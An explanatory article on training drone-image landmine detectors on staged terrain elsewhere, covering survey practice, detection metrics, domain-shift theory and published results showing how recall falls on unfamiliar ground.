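# Training a landmine detector on images from other terrain: how reliable it is where it is used

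## How mines are found in drone photographs, and why the training images come from other ground

Some organisations that clear minefields now search drone photographs with a *detector*, a computer vision model that draws boxes around objects resembling mines and gives each box a confidence score. The detector learns from training images in which people have marked the mines. These images rarely come from minefields. Most show harmless mines that researchers laid out on safe ground, often in another country. The number of mines the detector finds in a real minefield depends a good deal on how closely the terrain there resembles the ground in the training images.

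Mines are one kind of *explosive ordnance*, a term that also covers cluster submunitions (small bombs scattered by a larger one), shells and other munitions that may still explode. Such ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the new edition of the annual Landmine Monitor. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026), citing the same edition, reports that civilians made up 84% of the casualties and that at least 65 countries and other areas have known or suspected contamination with antipersonnel or improvised mines.

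### From suspected land to usable land

*Land release* is the process of returning land suspected of containing explosive ordnance to use. Rabie and Basto (2026), in *Land Release Research Agenda*, published by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), define it as applying all reasonable effort to identify, delimit and remove explosive ordnance or the suspicion of it. Each national authority decides what counts as reasonable.

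The search for mines begins with non-technical survey, which gathers evidence without anyone entering the suspected area. Teams talk to residents, collect accident reports and old minefield maps, and study the land from a safe distance. Kyaw Lin Htut's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* describes how the demining organisation Norwegian People's Aid does this in Ukraine. Surveyors outline a *confirmed hazardous area* when they have direct evidence, such as a visible mine, a crater or the site of an accident. If they have only indirect evidence, such as a trench line or a second-hand account of minelaying, they outline a *suspected hazardous area* and deliberately draw it too large.

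Teams carry out a technical survey where the evidence calls for it. They investigate the ground with metal detectors, machines or trained animals to establish where it is contaminated, and redraw the outline to match. The next step is clearance, which is the removal or destruction of all explosive ordnance from a specified area to a specified depth, according to the international definition reproduced in GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*.

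According to Kyaw Lin Htut, a non-technical survey takes hours or days, a technical survey takes weeks or months, and clearance takes months or years. If the outline of a hazardous area is too large, a clearance team can therefore spend a long time searching ground that has no mines, and if it is too small, mines are left outside it. Between 2022 and 2025, Norwegian People's Aid surveyed more than 1.1 billion square metres of Ukraine and marked about 51 million of them, less than 5%, as hazardous.

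Drone photographs are used mainly in non-technical survey, because they let a team see inside a suspected area without entering it. They also help teams plan clearance, according to GICHD's *UAS application in NTS*, an account of a 2026 training course in Serbia. The distinction between non-technical and technical survey has recently become less strict. In January 2026 the sector adopted a revised international standard on land release, which replaces "non-technical" and "technical" with "non-intrusive" and "intrusive". It also recognises that remote sensing can serve the purpose of technical survey after proper trials, according to UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026). Rabie and Basto, writing some months later, still use the older terms, as does most of the literature on drones.

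### One survey, from the flight to the map

The pilot programs a back-and-forth path with the camera pointing straight down. For *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation*, Baur and Nitsche (2025) flew a drone 12 metres above a test field in Oklahoma. Photographs overlapped by 80% along each flight line and by 75% between neighbouring lines, so every patch of ground appeared in several photographs taken from slightly different positions. Photogrammetry software uses these differences to align the pictures and stitch them into an *orthomosaic*, a single flat image in which every point has map coordinates.

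Flight height determines how much of a mine the camera records. The width of ground that one pixel covers, the *ground sampling distance*, is

ground sampling distance = (sensor width × flight height) / (image width × focal length)

so flying twice as high doubles the width of each pixel on the ground and leaves a mine with a quarter of the pixels. In the Oklahoma flights a pixel covered between 0.2 and 0.3 centimetres. At the coarser of those values a mine with a surface of 250 square centimetres, about 16 centimetres across, measures some 50 pixels from side to side. From about 80 metres the same camera would give it only 7. Baur and Nitsche estimate that an analyst could still identify 90% of such objects from that height, though their estimate leaves out motion blur and assumes that nothing covers the mine.

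A drone photograph is several thousand pixels wide, and detectors usually work on much smaller images. Shrinking the photograph to fit would leave a mine too small to recognize. Software therefore cuts the photograph into tiles, normally with overlap so that a mine on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. The detector processes each tile and returns its boxes and scores. The software then merges duplicates, drops every box whose score falls below a chosen *confidence threshold*, and converts the positions of the remaining boxes into map coordinates.

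A person checks the detections. Norwegian People's Aid, for example, uses a commercial service called SpotlightAI, to which its staff upload the drone images. The service builds the orthomosaic and shows each detection to a reviewer, who marks it as confirmed, suspect or removed. Surveyors export the remaining points to their mapping software to help them outline the hazardous area. By October 2025 the organisation had processed more than a million images, over 750 survey tasks, and had some 17,600 confirmed points.

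This check catches false alarms better than missed mines. A reviewer who looks at the boxes can strike out a stone or a shrub within seconds. But a mine without a box never comes up for review, and can be left out of the evidence altogether, unless somebody also goes through the images frame by frame, as the Norwegian organisation's staff did before they had the software.

### Counting what the detector finds

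Suppose that a test field of one hectare holds 20 mines, and that a detector reports 20 boxes, of which 16 contain mines and 4 contain something else. *Recall* is the share of the mines present that the detector finds, here 16 of 20, or 0.80. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are mines, which also comes to 16 of 20. The two agree only by coincidence, since recall divides by the number of mines and precision by the number of boxes. They part company as soon as the operator moves the confidence threshold. The other rows in this table are equally invented, but the pattern is typical:

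| Confidence threshold | Mines found (of 20) | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how many mines there are in a given area. If the same 20 mines were scattered over ten hectares of similar ground, the detector at the middle threshold would still find 16 of them, but it would raise about 40 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 0.29, even though the detector itself had not changed. The number of false alarms per hectare would stay at 4, so it gives a survey team a better idea of the work ahead.

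Research papers tend to report a single score, *mAP@50*, which covers all thresholds at once. The "50" means that a detection counts as a hit if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 3 pixels, they share 70 pixels and together cover 130, which gives 0.54, a hit. With an offset of 4 pixels, the value is 0.43, and the detection counts as both a false alarm and a missed mine. The rule is harsher for objects only a few pixels wide, because a smaller offset is enough to fail it.

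*Average precision* then weights each gain in recall by the precision at which the detector achieves it. The three rows of the table give a rough value of 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 0.76. The last tenth of recall adds nothing because the detector never finds those two mines. The proper calculation takes a step for every detection. The "m" in mAP stands for the mean over all classes, such as several types of mine. The score is convenient for ranking models, but a survey team runs its detector at one threshold, and mAP@50 does not directly measure how many mines the detector misses there.

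### What a photograph can show

How well a detector works depends partly on how much of the ordnance is visible in the photographs. Baur, Lekhak and colleagues (2026) compared nine sensing methods on the Oklahoma field, where researchers had placed inert ordnance at recorded positions, in *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques*. Across 34 datasets, ordinary colour images had the highest detection rate for items on the surface, 94.8%, and 45.4% of the items were uniquely identifiable.

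Figures such as 94.8% are based on people's interpretation of the images and do not measure a detector's recall. The comparison uses the AIU index, which Baur and Nitsche had introduced the year before, to grade its images. The lowest grade, *visible anomaly*, requires only that something at the target's position differs from its surroundings. An *identifiable anomaly* has the characteristic shape and size of the item, or some telling feature. A *unique identifiable anomaly* is one an analyst would be unlikely to confuse with anything else. Mortar rounds often reach this top grade, but the PMN-1 mine, a short black cylinder that looks like a hockey puck from above, almost never does.

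In the 2025 work, Baur examined the stitched images at the known position of each piece of ordnance. Six colour flights gave 382 sightings, of which all were at least visible anomalies, 96.6% were identifiable and 47.6% were unique. In thermal images, only 26.3% of the items were identifiable. These percentages show how often an expert can recognise an item when looking in the right spot, and they leave out every item that soil or vegetation covered completely, because Baur and Nitsche excluded those. A detector that must search a whole field has a harder task and may find far fewer items.

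Even an expert can identify a smaller share of the visible items after they have spent time outdoors. On one of the Oklahoma plots, all 31 visible items were identifiable on the day the team laid them out, and 18 were unique. A year later, 33 items were at least partly visible, but only 24 were identifiable and 8 were unique. Grass and dirt partly covered eight of the nine that could no longer be identified, and the ninth blended into the background.

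A colour camera records light from the surface, so it cannot see buried ordnance. At best it shows disturbed soil above a mine, and higher resolution does not help. Other instruments can detect some buried items. Baur, Lekhak and colleagues found that handheld metal detectors and magnetometers picked up more than 95% of buried items containing iron but fewer than 10% of the plastic ones. Ground-penetrating radar found 55.6% of the buried plastic items when mounted on a cart and 18.2% when mounted on a drone. The radar drone had to fly half a metre above the ground, while the colour cameras flew at 12 metres, according to the data catalogue of the Demining Research Community, the non-profit group that runs the field. In *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, a doctoral thesis based on the same field, Baur concludes that colour photographs from drones are the most accurate and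 cheapest way to find surface ordnance, and that the traditional handheld metal detector remains the best instrument for finding buried ordnance.

### Why the training ground is somewhere else

A detector needs many marked examples. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dataset of surface mines with 33,771 images and 12,433 hand-drawn boxes, and it covers only two types of mine. Somebody has to know where the mines are in each image. Nobody can walk into a live minefield to lay out targets, confirm that a green shape is a mine and not a leaf, or look for mines that the grass hides from the camera. Clearance teams eventually learn the true positions, but often months or years after the flight, when the vegetation no longer matches the photographs.

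Many images of real minefields exist, including the million from Ukraine, but outsiders seldom get to use them. Lekhak and colleagues attribute the shortage of public datasets partly to limits on releasing operational data, along with safety, restricted access to sites and the availability of targets. For security reasons, Kyaw Lin Htut does not even name the Ukrainian region where the survey teams worked. Operational images would also be flawed training material if they were labelled only by reviewing the boxes a detector had drawn. Any mine the old detector missed would be unlabelled, and a new detector would learn to treat such mines as background.

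The remaining source of training images is staged scenes. Real mine bodies without their explosive are scarce, and the authorities control who may hold them, so many researchers use replicas, including painted 3D prints. Realistic, accessible test sites are also scarce, which Baur's thesis gives as the reason for building the Oklahoma field, located on a university's explosives range. The training images therefore show whatever ground a research group had permission to use. In the original SULAND dataset, which Lekhak and colleagues later revised, that was grass and gravel in Italy.

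The problem with this arrangement is *domain shift*, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it is used on. Training adjusts the model until some combination of colour, edges and texture separates the marked boxes from everything else in the training images, even if that combination would not identify mines on other ground. If every training mine is a dark object on pale gravel, the model may learn to detect only darkness against a pale background. In a wet ploughed field, it may then detect nothing, or mark every clod of earth as a mine.

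Testing on more images from the same gravel will not expose the problem, because the cue works there too. Researchers call this an *in-distribution test*. An *out-of-distribution test* uses images from other places, conditions or collections. Lekhak and colleagues cite an early detector for the PFM-1, a small mine scattered by aircraft and rockets. The detector was 99.3% accurate on test images that its developers had only partly withheld from training, and 71.5% accurate on images they had withheld completely.

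## Comparing the training terrain with the deployment terrain

The early PFM-1 detector lost almost 28 percentage points of accuracy on the images its developers had withheld completely. Such a loss does not show which difference between the two sets of images caused it, because ground, light, vegetation and camera tend to change together. SULAND's training images come from Italy and its out-of-distribution test images from the United States, but Lekhak and colleagues also list changes in slope, viewpoint, distance, and the size and colour of the mines. A survey team that wants to use an existing detector on new land can partly separate these differences by comparing the two terrains one property at a time. The team can make most of these comparisons before flying a drone over the suspected area.

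### Gathering evidence from safe ground

*Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label* (Malizia, Enting and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator usually knows the type of terrain and the family of ordnance to expect from non-technical survey and old clearance records. The operator can then photograph similar ground known to be safe, such as a cleared field or a road verge, with the drone and camera, and at the flight height, it intends to use later. A few photographs may be enough for a uniform meadow. If the site mixes scrub, asphalt and bare soil, the operator needs photographs of each.

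Safe ground can be a misleading substitute for the suspected land next to it, though, because people mow, graze and plough the safe ground, while the suspected land may have lain untouched for years. At Cuito Cuanavale in Angola, colour and thermal cameras on drones no longer show many of the trenches, bunkers and craters that would point to mines, because vegetation has grown over them, according to GIM International's *How UAV Lidar improves landmine clearance planning*. Photographs taken with a long lens from the edge of the suspected area, or recent satellite images, can show whether its vegetation is taller than on the safe side.

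The team needs the same facts about the training images. If nobody recorded the flight height or the camera, the team can measure how many pixels a mine spans in the images.

### Camera and flight height

The size of a mine in pixels is the easiest difference to calculate. Sensor width divided by image width is the *pixel pitch*, the width of a single pixel on the sensor, so the formula for ground sampling distance shortens to

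ground sampling distance = pixel pitch × flight height / focal length

Take a camera with pixels 2.4 micrometres wide and an 8.8-millimetre lens. From 10 metres, each pixel covers 0.0000024 × 10 / 0.0088 metres, or 0.27 centimetres, of ground. A PFM-1 is about 12 centimetres wide:

| Flight height | Ground sampling distance | Width of a PFM-1 | Pixels in a square around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.27 cm | 44 pixels | 1,936 |
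| 20 m | 0.55 cm | 22 pixels | 484 |
| 40 m | 1.09 cm | 11 pixels | 121 |

In images taken from 10 metres, the mine is 44 pixels across, and a detector trained on them learns the shape of its two wings. From 40 metres the mine is 11 pixels across and covers a sixteenth as many pixels, so the outline that distinguished it from a leaf may be lost. The New Voice of Ukraine's *UK researcher develops drone system to detect plastic landmines* gives 10 to 20 metres as the height needed for plastic mines of about this size. A team can shrink training images to imitate a higher flight, but enlarging images taken from 40 metres doesn't restore the missing detail.

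Slopes cause the same problem on a single flight. A drone that stays 20 metres above its take-off point is 10 metres above the top of a 10-metre hillock, and a mine there appears twice as wide in the image as one at take-off level. Comparing ground sampling distances across the whole site is therefore safer than comparing flight heights, and it also accounts for a change of camera.

### Vegetation

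Plants hide the mine itself, and no adjustment of the detector brings back the hidden part. The most direct measurement of the effect comes from Baur, Dewey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Effect of Vegetation Coverage on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles-Based Object Detection*. They drew synthetic grass over images of ordnance, let it grow step by step, and recorded how the recall of a YOLOv8 detector (one of a widely used family of fast detectors) fell as the grass hid more of the object. They describe the relationship with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, whose general form is

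recall = R / (1 + e^(k(o − m)))

Here *o* is the hidden share of the object, *R* is approximately the recall for an uncovered object, *m* is the hidden share at which recall is half of *R*, and *k* sets how abruptly recall drops. Recall hardly changes while only a few blades of grass cross the mine, then falls steeply as more of it is hidden, and levels off near zero.

Because of this shape, average cover is a poor guide to how many mines the detector will find. When plants hide 20% of the total mine surface in a field, the detector may still find nearly all the mines if a fifth of each one is hidden, but it misses a fifth of them if the plants completely cover one mine in five and leave the others bare.

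To apply the curve to real ground, the researchers needed the height of the plants. The photogrammetry software that produces an orthomosaic can also produce a *digital surface model*, a map of the height of whatever the camera saw, including the tops of plants. Their algorithm extracts vegetation height and cover from this model. Combined with the recall curve, these give a "detectability" map, which shows for each patch of the orthomosaic how likely the detector is to find an object there. They tested the method on a tarpaulin and eight kinds of ground, with these results for an object of 4 centimetres:

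| Surface | Mean vegetation height | Cover by plants of 4 cm or more | Predicted detectability | Items found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpaulin | 0.9 cm | 0.6% | 99.1% | 71 of 75 (95%) |
| Dirt | 0.7 cm | 1.4% | 99.1% | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Gravel | 1.2 cm | 1.6% | 99.1% | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| Salt flats | 1.1 cm | 3.8% | 99.0% | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Farm field | 6.2 cm | 4.2% | 98.4% | 60 of 72 (83%) |
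| Grass and dirt, first site | 3.3 cm | 5.6% | 97.8% | 77 of 100 (77%) |
| Grass and dirt, second site | 3.4 cm | 7.8% | 96.7% | 83 of 99 (84%) |
| Flower field | 13.3 cm | 20.0% | 81.0% | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| High vegetation | 12.4 cm | 19.6% | 77.9% | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The model correctly predicts the lowest recall for the two overgrown fields, but it greatly overestimates the level of recall. On gravel it predicts almost no misses, yet the detector missed one item in five. In high vegetation, the prediction is 23 points above the result. The model accounts only for plants, so its figure is best treated as an upper limit. Some of the counts are also small. The detector found 25 of 30 items on the salt flats, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

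Within one field, the variation in predicted detectability can matter more than the mean. Its standard deviation was 30 points in high vegetation and less than 1 point on dirt. A map of predicted detectability can separate patches where a lack of detections is some evidence that there are no mines from patches where the images show only grass. Baur suggests in his thesis that the method can also help teams choose where to fly and at what time of year. Before the first flight, a team can run it on photographs of safe ground next to the field, provided that the plants there are about as tall as those in the field.

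### Soil, stones and debris

Gravel and dirt had almost the same vegetation in that study, but the detector found 95% of the items on dirt and 80% on gravel. With 75 and 100 items, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The surface is a plausible cause, because gravel has thousands of mine-sized stones with edges and shadows similar to a mine's. The light or the selection of items may also have differed.

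Soil colour changes the contrast between the mine and its surroundings. A green PFM-1 is conspicuous on pale sand and easy to miss in clover, and rain can darken a field between flights. The effect probably depends on the shape of the mine. Malizia and colleagues trained detectors on artificial images of the PFM-1 and the PMA-2, a small round mine. Changing the surface appearance of the objects affected recall considerably for the PMA-2 but hardly at all for the PFM-1. They suspect that a detector can identify the PFM-1 by its butterfly outline alone, but has to recognise the PMA-2, a low-contrast disc, by its surface.

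War debris is harder to prepare for, because researchers usually lay out their training mines on ground that is clear of it. A former front line may be strewn with shell fragments, ration tins, cable and torn plastic. If the only round, dark objects in the training images were mines, the detector has not been trained to distinguish a mine from a jar lid. This causes false alarms, and if the operator raises the confidence threshold to get rid of them, recall falls.

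### Light, age and mine type

An object 5 centimetres high casts a shadow about 3 centimetres long when the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, and about 14 centimetres long when the sun is at 20 degrees. A detector trained on images from sunny mornings may come to depend on these shadows, which disappear under cloud. The season also changes the colour of the whole scene. The same meadow is green in May, yellow in August and perhaps white in January.

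Existing datasets cover only part of this range. For *AMLID* (2025), Gallagher and Oughton photographed imitations of 21 mine types from four heights, in two seasons and under three kinds of light. The 12,078 labelled colour and thermal images let researchers study light and season separately from place, but Lekhak and colleagues observe that the dataset does not cover unseen regions or a wide range of soils.

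Mines also change after they are laid. Paint fades, metal rusts, rain splashes mud over the casing, and soil and leaves gradually cover it. Training images usually show clean objects that have just been put down. On the Oklahoma field, several items were unidentifiable after one year outdoors. Computer-generated mines can be even cleaner. Malizia and colleagues report that their 3D models lack weathering, dirt and paint wear, among other things. The comparison should therefore include the date the mines were laid, if a survey can establish it.

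The last item to compare is the list of mine types. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) describes a similar problem with camera traps, which are automatic wildlife cameras. When biologists used a trained model in a new region, its accuracy sometimes fell sharply, partly because the backgrounds were new and partly because the region had species absent from its training images. A detector trained on the PFM-1 and the PMA-2 may also detect other small plastic mines, but its test scores are no evidence that it will. If the records for a site mention five types of ordnance and the training images show only two of them, the team has no recall figure for the other three.

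### How a model comes to depend on the background

A person who has seen a mine on gravel will usually recognise it on grass. Detectors do this less reliably, because patterns in the surroundings can be just as useful in training for finding the labelled mines as patterns in the mines themselves. On a staged plot, for example, mines may lie on trampled grass, at regular intervals or always in the middle of the frame. Researchers interviewed by Rock-Torcivia (2026) in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* say that even a letter cut into inert mines to mark them as training devices may serve as a cue.

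*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) is the classic demonstration that an image classifier can be less accurate in places it wasn't trained on. It used photographs of animals from camera traps in the American Southwest. A classifier was trained on images from ten cameras, then tested on other images from those ten and on images from nine new cameras. All the cameras were in the same region and photographed the same species in a similar mix. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19% of images from the familiar locations and 41% of images from the new ones.

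They repeated the experiment with images cropped closely around each animal, which removes most of the background. Errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Background evidently caused many of the mistakes, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so light, viewpoint or the remaining strip of background must have mattered too. They also show that a commercial image-recognition service correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top labels were for water and sand, and none were for an animal.

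When a team compares its land with a training set, the number of separate sites and dates is more informative than the number of images. A drone that flies back and forth over one staged minefield produces thousands of overlapping frames, so a training set of 20,000 images may contain only a handful of distinct backgrounds. Camera traps are a more extreme case, since each one photographs the same few square metres for months.

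### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort these differences by what they alter. Let *x* be an image tile and *y* the correct answer, mine or no mine. The training terrain and the deployment terrain can then differ in three ways:

- The images change, written *p(x)*. Red soil replaces grey, or the grass is taller. A mine would still be recognisable as a mine to somebody who knew what to look for.
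- The meaning of an image changes, written *p(y|x)*, the probability of a mine given that image. On the training plot every dark disc was a mine, while on an abandoned farm most dark discs are rubbish.
- The frequency of mines changes, written *p(y)*. On its own, this alters precision but not recall.

Real sites usually combine these kinds of change. Distinguishing them is useful because unlabelled photographs can reveal a change in *p(x)*, but detecting a change in *p(y|x)* requires someone to find out what the objects in the photographs are.

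### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theoretical result on the subject connects the error of a model on new data to the distance between the old data and the new. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for a model *h* chosen from a class of models *H*,

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The *source* is the training terrain and the *target* is the deployment terrain. Source error is the share of source images that the model gets wrong.

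The divergence *d* compares pairs of models from the class. Each pair has two disagreement rates, one on source images and one on target images. The largest gap between these rates, over all pairs, is ½*d*, which ranges from 0 to 1. If every pair disagrees equally often on both terrains, the term is zero, even when the landscapes look quite different to a person.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both terrains that any single model in the class can achieve. When λ is large, no model in the class works well on both terrains, so training on the source terrain alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for the deployment terrain.

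The bound follows from three inequalities, in which *h\** is the best joint model. The error of *h* on the target is at most the error of *h\** there plus the rate at which *h* and *h\** disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½*d*. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

The bound is helpful for thinking about a minefield, but it yields no usable number for one. Calculating λ requires labelled images from the deployment terrain, and a team with enough of those could measure recall directly. The divergence term, ½*d*, is also likely to be at or near its maximum of 1, because a flexible neural network can easily distinguish images of Italian gravel from images of a Ukrainian wheat field. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) shows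 that ½*d* equals 1 if some pair of models disagrees on every image in one set and on none in the other. The bound on the error is then at least 100%, so it rules nothing out.

Estimating *d* from a finite number of photographs adds a further term,

4 √((2v log(2n) + log(2/δ)) / n)

where *v* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is, *n* is the number of images from each terrain, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a neural network, and 10,000 images from each site, this term alone comes to about 178, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take some 80 billion images from each site.

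Even a tight bound on the error rate would not show that the detector finds mines. If one tile in 10,000 contains a mine, a model that never detects anything has an error rate of 0.01% and a recall of zero.

No formula can remove the need for some assumption about the deployment terrain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that this is because a model that learns only from source data cannot guarantee low error on two target problems that require opposite answers. For example, photographs of two sites might be indistinguishable, with small green shapes in the grass that are mines at one site and leaves at the other. Any detector would give the same output for both sites, so it would be wrong at one of them. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct labelling to differ little between domains in practice, which is reasonable for their examples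 of spam and product reviews but riskier to assume on a battlefield full of debris.

### Measuring the distance between two sites

The theory does suggest a practical test. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler relative of *d* by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. A team can label every tile from the training terrain 0 and every tile from the safe ground near the deployment site 1, train the classifier on part of the tiles, and test it on the rest. If *a* and *b* are the shares of tiles from each site that it assigns to the wrong one, the distance is

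2 × (1 − (a + b))

A classifier that can only guess mislabels half the images from each terrain, which gives a distance of 0. If it mislabels 10% from each, the distance is 1.6, and if it mislabels none, the distance is 2.

A high value may reflect differences in the camera, image compression or cloud cover rather than the ground. The team can check this by running the same test on two flights over the training terrain on different dates. If those flights are nearly as easy to separate as the two terrains, most of the measured distance has little to do with the ground. The team should also hold back whole flights for testing, because neighbouring frames overlap and a classifier can recognise a patch of ground it has already seen.

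The other common method uses *embeddings*. A network trained on ordinary photographs converts each tile into a long list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The Kernel Inception Distance adds the average similarity between tiles within one site to the average within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sites. For survey work, it may be more useful to find the nearest training tile for each deployment tile. Tiles without a close match show which parts of the site are unlike the training terrain, perhaps a burnt strip or a rubbish heap, and the team can look at those photographs.

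Neither method measures recall. The reference photographs show empty ground, so they don't show how a mine would look on it. Even in a tile that contains a PFM-1, a square around the mine fills only about 0.1% of the 640 by 640 pixels at 20 metres. The measured difference between two sites may also be large because of a difference in grass colour that the detector ignores, or small even though one site has a kind of leaf that the detector mistakes for a mine.

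Malizia and colleagues tested whether image distance predicted detector performance. They generated several sets of artificial training images, measured the Kernel Inception Distance from each set to real photographs of the test site, and compared it with the score of a detector trained on that set. The rank correlation was −0.19 (p = 0.60), which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The crudest set, plain computer renderings, stood out by its distance and also produced the worst detector, but distance did not correctly rank the other sets by detector score. The study covered one site and a small number of training sets, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

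Other techniques predict accuracy from the model's own behaviour on unlabelled images, for example from its average confidence. Rosenfeld and Garg tested four of them on 11 image-classification benchmarks. For models trained without methods for making the two domains look alike, the predicted error was at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. The predictions were most overoptimistic where accuracy had fallen furthest. Their own method trains a second model to agree with the first on the source images and disagree with it as much as possible on the target images, then uses the extra disagreement to estimate how much the error could rise. The resulting upper limit on the error held in 99% of the same cases, but was off by about 15 percentage points on average. It assumes that the first model's error rises no more between source and target than its disagreement with the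 second model does. Like the Ben-David bound, it limits the share of wrong classifications, which can be tiny even when a detector misses many mines, because mines are rare.

A survey team has reason to expect trouble if the distance between the training and deployment images is large, but it can't assume good recall just because the distance is small. Comparing the terrains property by property is more useful for deciding what to do next. The team can remove some mismatches by flying lower, using the same camera as in the training images or waiting until the grass has died back. If the soil, debris or mine types are unfamiliar, the team needs new training images and a new test. Where dense plants cover the ground all year, better training images will not help, and the team has to mark those patches as unsearched.

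## How much detection falls on unfamiliar ground

The distance between two sets of photographs does not predict recall, so measuring how much recall a detector loses on new ground requires testing it there. Few research groups have published results from such tests with mines. Their tests use inert mines and replicas, almost all PFM-1s or PMA-2s, and the new ground ranges from another part of the same campus to another continent.

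### One flight held back

The oldest result is the pair of figures that Lekhak and colleagues cite for the PFM-1, 99.3% and 71.5%. It comes from Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines*. They used Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. It had to find PFM-1s and the aluminium casings that scatter them. The images came from seven drone flights over inert mines in New York State, and the researchers divided them into training and test images in two ways:

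| Training images | Test images | PFM-1 | Casing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of the images from all seven flights | The other 30% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Six flights over grass and rubble, autumn 2019 | One flight over rubble, autumn 2017 | 70.3% | 72.7% | 71.5% |

These scores are average precision, although later papers call them accuracy or a rate of successful detection. The 71.5% is therefore not the share of mines that the detector found.

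With the random split, every flight contributed images to both training and testing, so the detector had already seen the same ground in the same light. With the other split, the detector had seen rubble in training, but only from other flights. The country, mine type and broad terrain type stayed the same, so the drop in detection probably came from something more specific, such as the plot, the weather or the layout of the mines.

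The test was also small, with 183 image tiles in the whole study by Lekhak and colleagues. Processing took 1.87 seconds for the withheld flight and 5.47 seconds for the random 30%, which suggests that the lower score comes from about 20 tiles. The software that cut up the images discarded any tile without a mine or casing, so neither score measures how many false alarms the detector would raise over empty ground.

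### A larger training set

In *How to Implement Drones and Machine Learning to Reduce Time, Costs*, Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) repeated their earlier experiment with more than three times as much training data. They used 25 stitched images of staged minefields, each 10 by 20 metres, on rubble, sand and two kinds of grass. The images contained 590 PFM-1s and 136 casings. This time they also included tiles without objects.

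They measured performance with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall at a single confidence threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the best random split, the detector scored 0.95 for mines and 0.89 for casings. The best result on withheld flights came from three stitched images of a rubble site in Chenango Valley State Park, where the detector scored 0.86 for mines and 0.98 for casings. The mean is 0.92 in both tests, so it does not show that mines were harder to find at the new site and casings were easier.

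With an F1 score of 0.86, recall could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. The lower limit is F1 / (2 − F1), which is the recall if precision is perfect. The score is also the highest from the withheld flights, and the researchers point out that the training set still included environments similar to the withheld one.

The random split probably also makes the detector look better than it is. Neighbouring tiles overlapped by 10%, a strip wide enough to hold a whole PFM-1, and about a fifth of the ground lay in such strips. A mine there appeared in two or more tiles, and the split could put one of those tiles in the training set and another in the test set.

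In their abstract, the researchers report that accuracy rose from 71.5% to 91.8%. The first number is average precision and the second appears to be the mean F1 score, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. More varied training images probably helped, but the researchers also changed the tile size, overlap and detector settings at the same time.

Later accounts simplified the result further. On a project web page, Steinberg gives an accuracy of 92.0%, and Scientific American mentions a "reported detection rate of about 90 percent" for the team's drones. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 experiment measured what share of mines the system finds on a new minefield, but readers could easily take these figures to mean that it finds nine out of ten.

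### A collapse on one campus

The largest published fall in recall apparently occurred in a study carried out entirely at Binghamton University in New York State. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin (2026) trained two versions of YOLOv11, a successor to YOLOv8. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary of the paper, *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air*, they took more than 5,800 photographs of a single inert PFM-1. They used both drones and smartphones, and photographed the mine in several seasons on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and plant litter.

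One model learned from these images and from pictures of the background alone. The other also learned from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects, which gave it practice at telling a mine from other things. The researchers tested both on held-out images from the original collection and then on images they had collected separately. Rock-Torcivia reports these results:

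| Model | Precision, original collection | Recall, original collection | Precision, separate collection | Recall, separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 images only | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
| PFM-1 images and COCO | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the original collection, with precision of 78% to 91% and recall of 76% to 88%. Those figures come from *validation* images, which developers use during training to compare versions of a model, while Rock-Torcivia's come from a final test on other images. The abstract and the press report give matching figures for the separate collection.

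The first model's precision rose on the new images, but it missed most of the mines. For every 100 mines in the original test, it found 93 and raised about 70 false alarms. For every 100 in the separate collection, it found 24 and raised about 8. It drew a fifth as many boxes per mine, and three out of four contained a mine. A reviewer who saw only those boxes might well conclude that the detector was working.

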